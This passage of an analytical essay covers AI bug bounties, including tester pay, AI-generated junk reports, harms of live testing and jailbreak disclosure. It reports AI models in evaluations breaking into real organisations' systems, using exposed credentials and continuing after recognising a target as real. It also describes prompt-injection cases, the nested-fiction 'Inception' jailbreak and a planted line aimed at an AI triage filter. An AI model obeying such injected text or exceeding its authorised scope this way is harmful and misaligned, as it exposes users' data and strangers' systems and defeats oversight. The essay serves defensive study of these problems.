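A tester could also sell a flaw to criminals or to a firm that resells flaws to governments. Such firms have advertised payments of millions of dollars for ways to break into phones, though the advertisements don't prove that any sales took place. There is little reliable evidence of what buyers pay for flaws in AI products. Many of these flaws are probably worth less than phone flaws of similar severity, because OpenAI or Google can repair a flaw on its own servers for every customer at once, while a phone may stay vulnerable until its owner installs an update.

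Some testers would not sell to criminals at any price, and others would worry about prison, so a bounty doesn't need to match what criminals would pay to get a report. Maillart and colleagues recommend making payment quick and predictable, so that testers have less reason to look for another buyer.

A company that pays a bounty can't be sure that the seller hasn't also sold the flaw to someone else. In 2022 a person using a pseudonym reported a serious, previously unknown flaw to Sophos and received $20,000. Sophos later discovered that attackers had used the flaw before the report arrived. The person claimed to be in Japan, but the device's internet address pointed to China, where Sophos believes the attackers were based. Sophos says it doesn't have enough evidence to link the person to the attackers. If they were linked, someone exploited the flaw and then collected a bounty for it. Sophos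 still benefited from the report, because it could then repair the flaw.

### The company as buyer and judge

The company that pays for a flaw also decides whether the flaw was in scope and how severe it was. Both decisions affect the company's costs, and the tester has little say in either.

Security researcher Aonan Guan attacked AI agents that work on code in GitHub, a service where programmers store and review software. In one attack, Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed code change. Anthropic's security review agent followed them and posted secret access keys in a public comment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, and paid $100. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, first dismissed a similar flaw in its Copilot agent as a known issue that it could not reproduce,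 and later paid $500.

The low payments give testers little reason to look for more flaws of this kind. At $100 for 40 hours' work, a tester would earn $2.50 an hour, even if they were certain to find such a flaw and report it first.

A company's own losses are also a poor measure of what finding a flaw is worth. If an assistant leaks a customer's invoices, the customer suffers much of the harm. If a hiring assistant ranks one group lower, most of the harm falls on applicants, who may never learn why they were rejected. A company that pays only for what a flaw would cost the company will offer too little for reports of either problem, and it can avoid paying for reports of bias at all by leaving bias out of scope.

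Testers talk to one another and can easily go elsewhere, which limits how much companies can underpay them. A bounty platform can also help settle disputes. Sophos cites disagreements over severity and scope as one reason it uses Bugcrowd. But companies are the platform's customers, so the platform is not fully independent.

Payment may also discourage criticism. A tester near the top of OpenAI's loyalty scheme would risk losing larger bonuses by falling out with the company in public, a risk a newcomer would not face. Nobody appears to have measured how often this keeps testers quiet. Guan and the Hacktron researchers took the companies' money and still published detailed accounts. These two examples don't show how common silence is, because testers who kept quiet to protect their income would not appear in the public record.

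### Do bounties replace salaried testers?

A company could use a bounty to get cheap labour. At Ines's odds, it takes about 14 searches of 40 hours each, or some 570 hours, to find one valid flaw that nobody has reported before. The company pays $5,000 for it, while a salaried tester at $75 an hour would cost about $43,000 for the same time. A salaried tester would probably work faster, with access to the source code and to colleagues who know the product, but the difference is still large enough to tempt a company.

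A bounty is also good publicity. The company can announce a six-figure maximum reward and thousands of participants without saying how many people it employs to test its products. Some organisations presumably treat bounties as a public relations exercise, since Sophos warns other organisations against it.

The main reply is that outsiders find different flaws. Maillart and colleagues found that even productive testers discovered only a limited number of flaws in any one programme. They conclude that a large, changing crowd can find flaws that a fixed team can't, because each person brings different skills and habits. For the same reason, they criticise Uber's plan to recruit staff through its bounty. They argue that hiring the best testers could discourage those who don't expect a job offer and shrink the crowd that made the bounty useful.

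OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal "Defense Factory", an automated operation that continuously looks for flaws, checks them and fixes them. OpenAI was building it in the same year that it raised its bounty rewards, which shows that a company can expand its internal testing and its bounty programme at once. Finding out whether OpenAI would have hired more testers without the bounty would require staffing figures from before and after companies opened their programmes.

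A bounty can't replace all salaried security work, because somebody has to check the reports. Checking them has recently become much more work.

### When a report costs almost nothing to write

Suppose someone asks a language model to invent a convincing report about a product, spends two minutes on it, and has a 1% chance of collecting $500. The expected pay is $5 per report, or $150 an hour, more than four times what Ines could expect from a $20,000 flaw. If an engineer needs an hour to check each report, one hour of sending creates 30 hours of checking. (These numbers are also invented.)

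*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) explains that before language models, good writing used to go with careful analysis, so reviewers could often dismiss badly written reports quickly. Now they have to check whether a well-organised report describes a real flaw, work that *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) describes as still largely manual. Sophos engineers spent part of a weekend on a call trying to reproduce a vividly described attack that turned out to be entirely made up.

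On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty, which covers software it publishes for anyone to read and reuse, such as the Go programming language. Google blamed a sharp rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It promised an update in early 2027 and directed testers in the meantime to its other bounties and to a scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Google had complained about invented and trivial reports as early as March (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

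Open-source software is especially exposed to bad bug reports because anyone can download the code and have a model search it. To test a live AI product properly, testers need accounts and must run the attack against the company's service. Honest but mistaken reports therefore take more time and effort to produce, but this doesn't stop fabricated reports, which require no testing.

AI also helps people find real flaws. *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 bug reports filed between January 2024 and September 2026 in 101 open-source projects. The share of reports that involved AI rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Maintainers (the people who run the projects) also confirmed a growing share of the AI-involved reports on which they reached a verdict, up about five percentage points per quarter. Reports were more likely to be valid when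 people used AI to reproduce or diagnose the problem, but not when they used it to write the report. Maintainers still rejected 23.5% of AI-made demonstrations of a bug, compared with 5.1% of other demonstrations.

Most of these were ordinary bug reports with no bounty attached, so the results may not apply to people who write reports for money. The researchers also used language models to classify the reports. They could detect AI only when something in the discussion revealed it, so the true share is probably higher than 8.3%.

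The problem can change quickly, as it did for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. About 15% of its security reports had historically been valid, but the share fell to 5% in 2025, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026). The project stopped paying bounties in January 2026. By April the share had recovered to about 16%, and in October curl's maintainer described the reports as "high volume, high quality", according to Liu and colleagues.

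The number of reports did not fall after the payments ended, so ending them may not have caused the recovery. Some people evidently send reports for credit, practice or the good of the project. The tools improved over the same months, which probably explains at least part of the recovery. A project that receives many good reports still has too much to read, and it can't solve that problem by rejecting them.

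### How unpaid reports add up

Sophos runs a bounty for ordinary software, not AI products, but it publishes unusually complete totals. Since December 2017 it has paid for 1,343 flaws out of 7,091 submissions, or one in 5.3. If unpaid reports tripled and paid ones stayed the same, Sophos would have 18,587 submissions and pay for one in 13.8.

If checking a submission takes an hour and costs $75, Sophos would currently spend about $400 on checking for each flaw it paid for, slightly less than its average reward of $447. After the increase, it would spend about $1,040, more than twice the reward. A company in that position may save more by improving its triage than by cutting its rewards.

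An unpaid report can still be valid. Sophos's unpaid submissions include duplicates, reports of flaws that were out of scope or already public, mistakes, and invented flaws. A duplicate may accurately describe a dangerous flaw, and an out-of-scope report may be very useful. The ratio therefore measures the work behind each payment, not the honesty or skill of testers. Google's early experience with AI products was similar. About one in six reports led a product team to reduce a risk, a rate close to that of its other programmes.

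### Raising the price of a bad report

In July 2026 GitHub lowered the public rewards in its bug bounty and limited submissions from unproven testers. The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that public rewards fell by at least half at every severity level. Critical flaws had earned $20,000 to $30,000 or more. The table shows the new rewards and the record a tester needs to join the invitation-only VIP programme (GitHub, 2026).

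| Severity | Public reward | VIP reward | Finds needed to qualify for VIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | Seven |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | Four |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | Two |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | One |

The rewards for a high-severity flaw match Ines's two examples. By her odds, the same search would earn $8.75 an hour as a member of the public and $35 an hour as a VIP. This gap gives testers a strong reason to build a record, but the fastest way to build one may not be the way GitHub wants. If only first reports count, Ines would need about 1,140 hours on average to make two deep finds. At the odds for a quick check, she could make seven small finds in about 280 hours. GitHub tells testers that they earn more by submitting better reports, but someone could still qualify as a VIP with a lot of shallow work.

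Testers without a sufficient record on HackerOne can make up to four initial submissions to GitHub's public programme. This limit is enough for a newcomer with one real flaw and stops a single account from sending hundreds of reports, but it does less to stop someone who opens many accounts. GitHub had already asked testers to prepare a working demonstration before submitting, which is probably the better filter because producing one takes some real work. For an AI product, a company could ask for the exact inputs, a recording and the number of successful runs, all of which Ines included in her report anyway.

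Strict limits can also block good testers. Apple capped how many reports a person could file and added a 30-day waiting period. Bynario, a security firm that uses AI to find flaws, had filed 50 reports in three weeks when it found a serious flaw in Apple's Mac software. Because of the limits, the firm could not report the flaw promptly. Apple eventually contacted Bynario and fixed it, according to The Next Web. A limit that rose with a tester's record of valid reports would have caused less trouble.

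Reputation scores can supply that record. HackerOne adds seven points for a resolved flaw and subtracts five for an invalid report, so someone whose reports are valid less than about 42% of the time will lose points on average. Careless testers' scores fall after a few reports, but the scores give a company little information about newcomers, some of whom were among the most valuable testers in Google's data. The curl project tried reputation-based methods, submission forms and attempts to detect AI-written text, and found them ineffective.

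If testers had to pay a refundable $20 deposit with each report and lost it when the report was invalid, the invented report with a 1% chance of earning $500 would go from an expected gain of $5 to an expected loss of about $15. Ines, who has run her attack twenty times and might be 80% sure that the company will accept it, would lose an average of only $4 of her deposit. The company would have to refund deposits for duplicates, since a tester can't know what others have reported. It would also need to give forfeited deposits to someone else, or it would profit from rejecting reports. Even $20 could put off a student in a poor country, and many people who found a flaw by accident would not bother to report it. GitHub and Apple chose limits instead, so the case for deposits relies more on calculations like these than on experience.

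Companies can also pay less for flaws that AI finds easily. Google cut rewards for routine flaws in Android and Chrome and kept its highest rewards for attacks that AI can't yet produce. It still expected to pay more in total in 2026 than the year before, according to SecurityWeek. Companies that do this will need to update their rewards often, because an attack that takes an expert weeks this year may be routine by next summer. They will also still need outsiders or their own staff to look for the flaws that AI finds easily, because criminals can find them easily too.

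Automated triage is the most promising way to handle large numbers of honest reports. Sophos proposes software that starts a clean copy of the product, repeats the submitted attack and confirms or rejects the claim before a person reads it. This would especially suit prompt injection, because software can easily run an invitation 300 times and report a success rate. It would fail in cases like Ines's, where the first attempt didn't work because the test account lacked permission to send mail. The system should therefore send failed attempts back with a question instead of closing them.

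Even an accurate filter would discard some real flaws. Suppose Sophos had the 18,587 submissions from the example above and a filter that removed 95% of the unpaid reports but wrongly removed 5% of the paid ones. Its staff would pay for about 60% of the reports they read, instead of about 7%, but they would never see about 67 flaws that deserved payment. These losses would matter most if the missed flaws involved unusual attacks, which a filter trained on past reports is most likely to misjudge. Staff could estimate the losses by reading a random sample of what the filter rejects.

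If the filter is a language model, testers can attack it too. A report on prompt injection has to contain text written to hijack a model, and a dishonest tester could add a line telling the filter to rate the report as critical. Guan's attack on Anthropic's review agent worked in a similar way. A company can reduce this risk by using the model only to sort and summarise reports, and basing payment on a person's judgement or on a test that the report's author can't influence.

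## Harm that testing a live product can cause

Testing a live AI product can hurt people outside the company, because the tester is attacking a system they use. A test may expose their data, damage services connected to the product or release dangerous information. It may also distress the tester. Companies seldom publish accounts of bounty tests that went wrong, so outsiders can't tell how often testing causes harm, and some of the best evidence comes from related kinds of testing.

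### Other users' data

The most convincing way to prove that an assistant leaks data is to make it leak some. With a conventional flaw, the tester can often limit how much data comes out, for example by opening only one file, but an assistant asked for the latest invoice may send six months of correspondence.

Testing with her own accounts solves most of this problem for Ines. She fills the victim's mailbox with invented messages and puts an unusual phrase in the invoice. If the phrase arrives at the attacker's address, she has proved the leak without moving anybody else's data. She can also repeat the attack as often as she likes, which matters because OpenAI wants an injection to work at least half the time, while Microsoft prohibits testers from using a flaw any further once they have a first proof. If each of her twenty runs exposed a different stranger, measuring the success rate would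 do real harm.

Planted data doesn't protect customers when the tester can't choose whose data comes out. A chatbot that mixes up its sessions might show the tester a random customer's conversation, so the first proof of the bug would also be a privacy breach. Microsoft and OpenAI both tell testers to stop, report it and delete the data when this happens. Microsoft also forbids testers to use other people's passwords or keys, even ones that have leaked publicly, or to move deeper into a system after breaking in.

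If a tester stops early, the company may underestimate the flaw. Had Hacktron's researchers stopped at the help forum, OpenAI might have thought the problem affected only the forum and not its source code. A tester can reduce this risk by describing the likely next step and asking permission to take it. HackerOne's *Code of Conduct* tells testers to ask the customer whenever they are unsure whether a test is safe.

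HackerOne's usual penalties for unsafe testing, which includes copying a whole database, are surprisingly mild. A first offence brings some education, and a permanent ban comes only with the sixth. Publishing a flaw without coordination brings a final warning and then a permanent ban. HackerOne may impose heavier penalties than these. Early publication can also put users in danger, but it is hard to see why copying strangers' records should be treated so much more leniently.

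### Connected services

An agent works through other firms' services, so an attack on the agent may also affect those firms. If a tester runs a shopping agent 300 times and it opens 40 pages of a small shop's website each time, the shop receives 12,000 requests it never agreed to. The agent might also place orders that somebody has to pack. OpenAI's attack on its office vending machine agent cancelled another customer's order, a small loss for that customer.

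The usual safeguard is a limit on traffic. Microsoft bans denial-of-service tests, which try to overload a system, and automated testing that generates excessive traffic. HackerOne also bans flooding people with notifications or forms unless the programme explicitly allows it. Neither sets a general numerical limit, so a tester has to guess how much traffic a small shop can handle.

Companies also warn testers about systems that belong to others, since a company's bounty can't authorise attacks on them. GitHub's *Rules of Engagement* restrict testing to sites that the tester knows GitHub operates, because other firms run some of the sites under its domain name. OpenAI requires tests involving MCP, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, to comply with the terms of service of the third parties involved.

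Ines can avoid most of the damage by testing against her own mail server and a mock shop. But the mock shop won't have the real one's fraud checks or order limits, which might have stopped the attack. She could do the first 299 runs on the mock shop and ask the real shop for permission to do the last one there.

### Dangerous information

When a tester gets a model to produce instructions for a weapon, those instructions remain in the chat history, the recording and the report. Platform staff and company engineers may handle copies. A leaked report is even more dangerous if the tester used a universal jailbreak.

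*Google Gemini and Grok handed BBC bomb-making tips* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the BBC used jailbreaks to get instructions for explosive devices from both live chatbots, and that licensed experts showed the instructions worked. This is evidence that chatbots can reveal dangerous information, but not that anyone has used a tester's findings to build a bomb. Checking the instructions also creates a hazard, because a novice who sees an expert's confirmation learns which ones to trust. A company would be wise to store the experts' verdicts separately from the instructions.

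To limit harm from testing that involves biological weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic rely mainly on private programmes and secrecy. A company could also add an invented compound to its list of forbidden subjects and ask testers to extract a harmless, made-up recipe for it. This would show whether a technique gets past the filters, but not whether the model still gives accurate answers about real toxins while under attack.

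HackerOne prohibits testers from putting explicit, violent or otherwise unlawful content in their reports. Read literally, the rule would stop a tester from attaching a bloody picture that an image generator should have refused to make, even though HackerOne's guide for customers suggests paying for a prompt that produces one. Presumably the customer and HackerOne agree on an exception, and a tester should get it in writing.

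### Distress to testers

Some testers have to read hateful or violent material for hours and think of ways to produce it. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that having to produce the material makes this work different from content moderation, in which people review what others have made. They point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a character they knew was not real. The participants showed physical signs of stress, even when the character communicated only by text.

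That is an analogy, and *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) reported that there was little direct research on people who attack AI models. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) have since measured the effect of one session. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, which many Koreans look down on, and asked them to make chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini produce the stereotypes they faced. The participants succeeded in 52 of 82 attempts.

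After 45 minutes, the 20 participants' distress had risen substantially, by an average of slightly more than the standard deviation of the individual changes (Cohen's d = 1.08). They also thought less highly of their group, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart and shame. Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and many valued the chance to protect others.

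The study had no comparison group, so any tiring task about a painful subject might have caused part of the same rise. But Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, and a public bounty does no such screening.

Longer exposure to harmful content may cause other problems. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who worked with such content and interviewed 22. People who spent more hours a week on it tended to sleep worse. Some who attacked models felt guiltier the better they did it. Only nine of the people surveyed attacked models, so the study is better evidence that testers can have these problems than of how often they do.

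Kim and colleagues warned participants beforehand, gave them a break and a debriefing, and paid them in full if they stopped early. In a bounty program, testers who stop because the material is upsetting earn nothing, and they may earn the most by continuing until the model produces the worst answer. Independent testers may also lack an employer's health benefits, and secrecy rules can make it harder for them to talk about what they saw.

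Companies that want this work done could pay a fixed fee per session and offer counselling. They could also supply some of the prompts, since one person Zhang and colleagues interviewed found it reassuring not to have written them. Most open bounties exclude this sort of content, so these measures are needed most in private programmes and among the staff who check the reports.

### A trap on a public web page

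Ines now tests an AI browser, which has a built-in agent that reads pages and acts for the user. She publishes a restaurant review on her own website and hides an instruction in it, telling any agent that reads the page to send the subject line of the user's newest email to her server. She visits the page from her test account, and the attack works. But a search engine also lists the page, and a stranger's agent reads it while looking for a restaurant. The next morning, Ines finds a subject line about the stranger's medical appointment in her server's log.

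Ines put a working attack where anyone's agent could find it, although she did not choose this victim. OpenAI's safety bounty requires victim accounts to be the tester's own, and this one belonged to a stranger. Good-faith research also has to be designed to avoid harm, so her good intentions are not enough. Her test would have been poorly designed even if no stranger had come across the page.

She could have given the page a long random URL, avoided linking to it, and taken it down after each session. Asking search engines not to list it would also have helped, though some crawlers ignore such requests. She might also have tried serving the page only to her own IP address, but this fails if the browser's agent fetches pages through the company's servers, because her visits and a stranger's could then look the same.

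The most useful change is to rewrite the instruction so that the agent sends a fixed word instead of a subject line. A stranger's visit then gives Ines no private information. She can use her own test account, with its planted messages, to show separately that the attack reaches the mailbox. She should not rely on an instruction such as "do this only if the user is Ines", because the agent may not follow instructions properly, which is the reason for the test.

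Once the stranger's data has arrived, Ines should take the page down, stop testing and tell the company when the request came in, so that it can identify the customer. Then she should delete the subject line. She shouldn't write to the stranger, because HackerOne forbids testers from contacting a customer's users. The company can reasonably pay her for the attack on her own account, but it should pay nothing extra for proof that the attack also worked on a member of the public, because that would give other testers a reason to leave their pages up.

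### When the tester uses an AI agent

Ines noticed the stranger's data because she read her log. If she had given the whole job to an AI agent, it might have counted the subject line as another success and continued. An agent can also send thousands of requests while its operator is away, and it can move from a listed system to an unlisted one without detecting the change. It may even read a hostile page and follow an attacker's instructions.

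HackerOne allows testers to use such agents, which it calls "hackbots", and pays for the flaws they find. The agents must follow each programme's rules and may not operate fully autonomously. A person has to confirm every flaw before submitting it, which keeps invented reports away from engineers. But the confirmation comes after the attack, too late to prevent harm to a stranger. Gray Swan requires a person to direct each agent during its contest, and on a live target that rule would be more useful than HackerOne's.

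### The evaluations that reached real companies

Two disclosures in July 2026 showed that AI models acting as automated attackers can break into organisations that have not given permission. Both concerned evaluations that companies ran on their own models, not bounty tests.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models went looking for the answers to the test. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Hugging Face described about 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the activity. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

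The news prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed.

The models were told to find a hidden piece of information in a simulation and were wrongly told that they had no internet access. In one exercise, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real, but it carried on. In a different exercise, a newer model stopped when it came to the same conclusion.

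In an incident much like the case of Ines's web page, a model published a booby-trapped software package, meant for an invented company, on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security firm unknown to the model, which used credentials from that system to go further into the firm's infrastructure.

Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if their instructions had clearly said what was in scope. A third case suggests this is optimistic. OpenAI (2026) reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute had given agents internet access for a hacking exercise, told them which networks they could attack, and named several systems they could not. The Institute still counted 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It had not told the agents how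 they were allowed to use the internet, but a tester writing rules for an agent will usually leave some gap.

Enforcing the scope outside the model is safer. Ines can run her agent on a machine that connects only to addresses on the programme's list, give it only the credentials for her test accounts, and cap its requests and spending. She should also have an alarm that halts the agent when unfamiliar data appears. The Institute contained its agents within about an hour of detecting unusual data transfers, but the evaluation had started three days earlier.

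These limits are harder to set for an AI browser, which has to visit the open web to do its job. Unlike a company running an evaluation, a bounty hunter can't disconnect the agent from the internet, because her target is online. Her one advantage is that she will probably be using a publicly available model with its safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what happened in its evaluations.

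### Who answers for an automated tester

HackerOne makes the operator responsible for whatever the agent does. This is the right starting point, because the operator chose the target, wrote the instructions and could have limited the agent's access. Anthropic took a similar view of its own incidents and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible, although an outside firm had helped run the evaluations.

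The law is less clear. Part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a prosecutor could call it reckless to remove a capable model's safeguards and leave it connected to outside networks. They cite a 1991 decision upholding the conviction of a man whose self-copying program spread through other people's computers without further direction from him.

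The law is hard to apply here because the access itself must be intentional. If Ines points an agent at a listed assistant and it breaks into an unlisted email provider, she meant to attack the assistant but not the provider. As of August 2026, no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. That month, an appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in a claim under the Act over Perplexity's shopping agents, according to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Those agents were acting for human users, so the ruling may not help someone whose agent acted on its own. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

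Even under a clear liability rule, the victim might not be compensated, because an agent can do more damage in a night than a person working alone could pay for. A company that invites automated testing could require testers to register their agents and insure against damage to third parties. The agent's maker should share the blame if the agent ignored a limit that the operator had set properly.

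### Are some products too dangerous to test live?

Suppose an AI agent adjusts the doses that hospital pumps give to patients. A safety engineer might reasonably say that outsiders should never attack the live system, even under rules that require them to stop early, because the first successful attack could give a patient an overdose.

The standard reply is that attackers test such systems anyway, so a ban on live testing removes only the people who would have reported what they found. This reply is strong for a mail assistant that anyone can sign up for, because criminals can reach the same product that Ines can, and she does little harm with two accounts of her own. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers prefer to attack deployed systems because flaws in products with millions of users pose an immediate risk.

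The reply fails for the hospital pumps because the testers' accidents add to any harm criminals do. If one live test in 10,000 disturbed a real patient's dose, a bounty that attracted 20,000 tests would harm two patients on average. To be worth running, the bounty would have to prevent more than two comparable injuries that tests on a copy could not have prevented.

The case for testing live products assumes that attackers already have the access and skill they need. Few people may know how to get a model to help with a biological weapon, and a large reward gives more people a reason to learn. If the product runs on a closed hospital network, opening it to testers may give criminals access they lacked.

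A company can let outsiders attack a copy of the product connected to a pump on a workbench. Some flaws, like Hacktron's route through the forum, will appear only in the live system. Staff can look for those when no patient is attached to the pump.

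## Who is told about a flaw and whether it is fixed

A reported flaw can still harm people until someone fixes it. Security researchers and software companies usually handle this period through coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company and keeps quiet for an agreed time, often 90 days, while the company develops a fix and distributes it to customers. The finder then publishes the details so customers can check they are protected and other engineers can avoid the same mistake. If the company doesn't answer, the finder can turn to a coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and companies, or publish once the deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a company could leave a flaw unfixed for years without anyone outside knowing.

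### Why AI flaws fit this procedure poorly

Coordinated disclosure works best when there is one mistake to correct, such as a missing check on a website. Retraining a filter or a model after a jailbreak only makes the attack succeed less often. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes a pattern going back to late 2022, in which another loophole opens whenever a company closes one. A company that cuts an attack's success rate from 65% to 2% has made real progress, but nobody has agreed how low the rate must go before the finder should treat the flaw as fixed.

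A repair may also stop working when the company replaces the model. Suppose a company has blocked 200 reported jailbreaks, and each has an independent 2% chance of working again on the next model. About four would return, and there is a 98% chance that at least one would. The company could catch them by rerunning every reported jailbreak before each launch, if it had kept the reports in a form that software can run.

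One technique may also work on several companies' models, so telling one company is not enough. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a coordinator at Carnegie Mellon University, published the notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, which describes a jailbreak called Inception. The user asks a model to imagine a fictional scenario and then a second one inside the first, where the model behaves as if it had no safety rules. The notice lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, and almost the same wording worked on all of them.

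The center notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days to respond and X 17. The center wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services, but it printed a statement only from DeepSeek and recorded that the other six had sent none. DeepSeek called Inception a traditional jailbreak, not an "architectural-level vulnerability". The center then marked DeepSeek as unaffected, although it also listed DeepSeek among the affected services. Readers could not tell from the notice which chatbots were now safe.

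### Anthropic as reporter and as recipient

Anthropic uses its models to find security holes in other organisations' software, so it reports flaws as well as receiving reports of them. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the time Anthropic gives those organisations from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change applies to flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027.

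Anthropic argues that the 90-day limit assumed that people had to write every fix by hand and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. It says neither assumption still holds, because models can now help write fixes and it sees more cases of the same flaw being found separately. The company doubts that a flaw will stay secret for 90 days.

If Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January and hears nothing, it will aim to contact an outside coordinator by 19 January and can publish on 3 February. If the software's maintainer releases a patch on 20 January, Anthropic will wait until 19 February to share the full technical details, so that users have time to install it. The company will negotiate a different timetable for flaws that nobody can repair quickly, such as those in critical infrastructure.

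Those exceptions may matter a lot for AI products. Microsoft took about four months to finish fixing EchoLeak, and Google may have taken as long with the Gemini calendar attack. A strict 30-day deadline could have made both attacks public while they still worked. Anthropic has also been lenient in practice. By November it had still not disclosed some serious flaws that it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

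Anthropic's terms for its invited jailbreak testers are very different. Testers sign a non-disclosure agreement that lets them reveal that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Without Anthropic's express consent, they may not disclose any jailbreak outside the programme, even one the company has resolved. They also may not describe the filters, the models they tested or the other participants.

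| | Software flaws that Anthropic reports to others | Jailbreaks that invited testers report to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for disclosure | 30 or 45 days from January 2027 | None |
| After a repair | Anthropic may publish full details 30 days later | The tester still needs Anthropic's consent |
| If attackers are already using the flaw | Seven days | The tester still needs Anthropic's consent |
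| Who controls publication | Anthropic, after giving the maintainer time | Anthropic, which may publish whatever testers submit |

In both columns Anthropic decides what the public learns. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the company handles ordinary security flaws in its own systems under a separate policy, and the jailbreak programme deals with biological weapons.

### Secrecy and publication

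The case for secrecy is strongest for that kind of jailbreak. When someone publishes a software flaw, customers can install an update or switch the software off. The people whom a biological weapon would endanger can't do anything similar, and most of them have never used the chatbot. A software patch also eventually makes publication safe, but retraining a filter doesn't, because an attacker can adapt the old technique or try it on a competitor's model.

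The argument for publication is that outsiders otherwise have to trust a company when it says a flaw is "resolved". A member of Anthropic's programme who noticed an old jailbreak working on a new model could tell the company, but would need its permission to tell anyone else, including another developer whose model had the same weakness. Secrecy also gives a company less reason to fix flaws quickly, which is why software researchers insist on disclosure deadlines.

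Anthropic's argument that secrets no longer last probably applies to jailbreaks too. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a method that the UK AI Security Institute developed in February 2026 to refine attacks automatically, using only a model's responses. In April the Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Few criminals have the Institute's skills, so secrecy still delays attackers, but a jailbreak that an expert team can find in hours won't stay secret for years.

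However, publicizing a flaw doesn't guarantee a repair. It works best when the company knows how to fix the flaw but hasn't made the effort. Futurism reports that computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University tested a jailbreak technique more than seven months after its discovery and found that it still worked on many leading models.

A reasonable compromise would withhold the working prompts for dangerous subjects and set a deadline for publishing everything else. After 90 days, for example, the company would publish the type of attack, the models it affected, the date of the report, and how often the attack succeeded before and after the repair. It would also send the prompts privately to other developers. Anthropic has published counts of jailbreaks and short descriptions of attacks in its research on filters, so this wouldn't require much more openness than it has already shown voluntarily.

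### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

Inception has since led to a dispute over what "resolved" means. Dave Kuszmar, who reported the jailbreak to the CERT Coordination Center, described his experience in *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side*, an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, summarised by the news site AInauten. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report, covers his more recent complaint. Kuszmar had found seven ways to jailbreak language models, which between them produced recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. Two worked on Claude, and he reported both to Anthropic, which marked them as resolved.

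A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026, Kuszmar tried Inception on Claude again, and by his account exactly the same prompts still worked. He also says that Anthropic didn't answer his reports. Without the company's explanation, there are several possibilities. Anthropic may have blocked the jailbreak in 2025 and let it return with a later model. It may have made the attack less reliable without stopping it, in which case one success would not be surprising. Or it may have closed the report without changing much, because the CERT Coordination Center rated the jailbreak as low in severity and Anthropic's strongest filters focus on biological threats.

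Kuszmar argues that even the simplest blocklist would have caught his prompts. A blocklist would have caught the exact wording, but it would be a poor defence against anyone who changed a few words. His point is a good one about testing, though, because rerunning a known prompt takes almost no effort. If a prompt that has been public for 19 months works on a current model, the company either did not rerun it or saw the result and decided to accept it. The company could clarify which happened by publishing what "resolved" meant in this case.

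### Flaws in the software that connects agents

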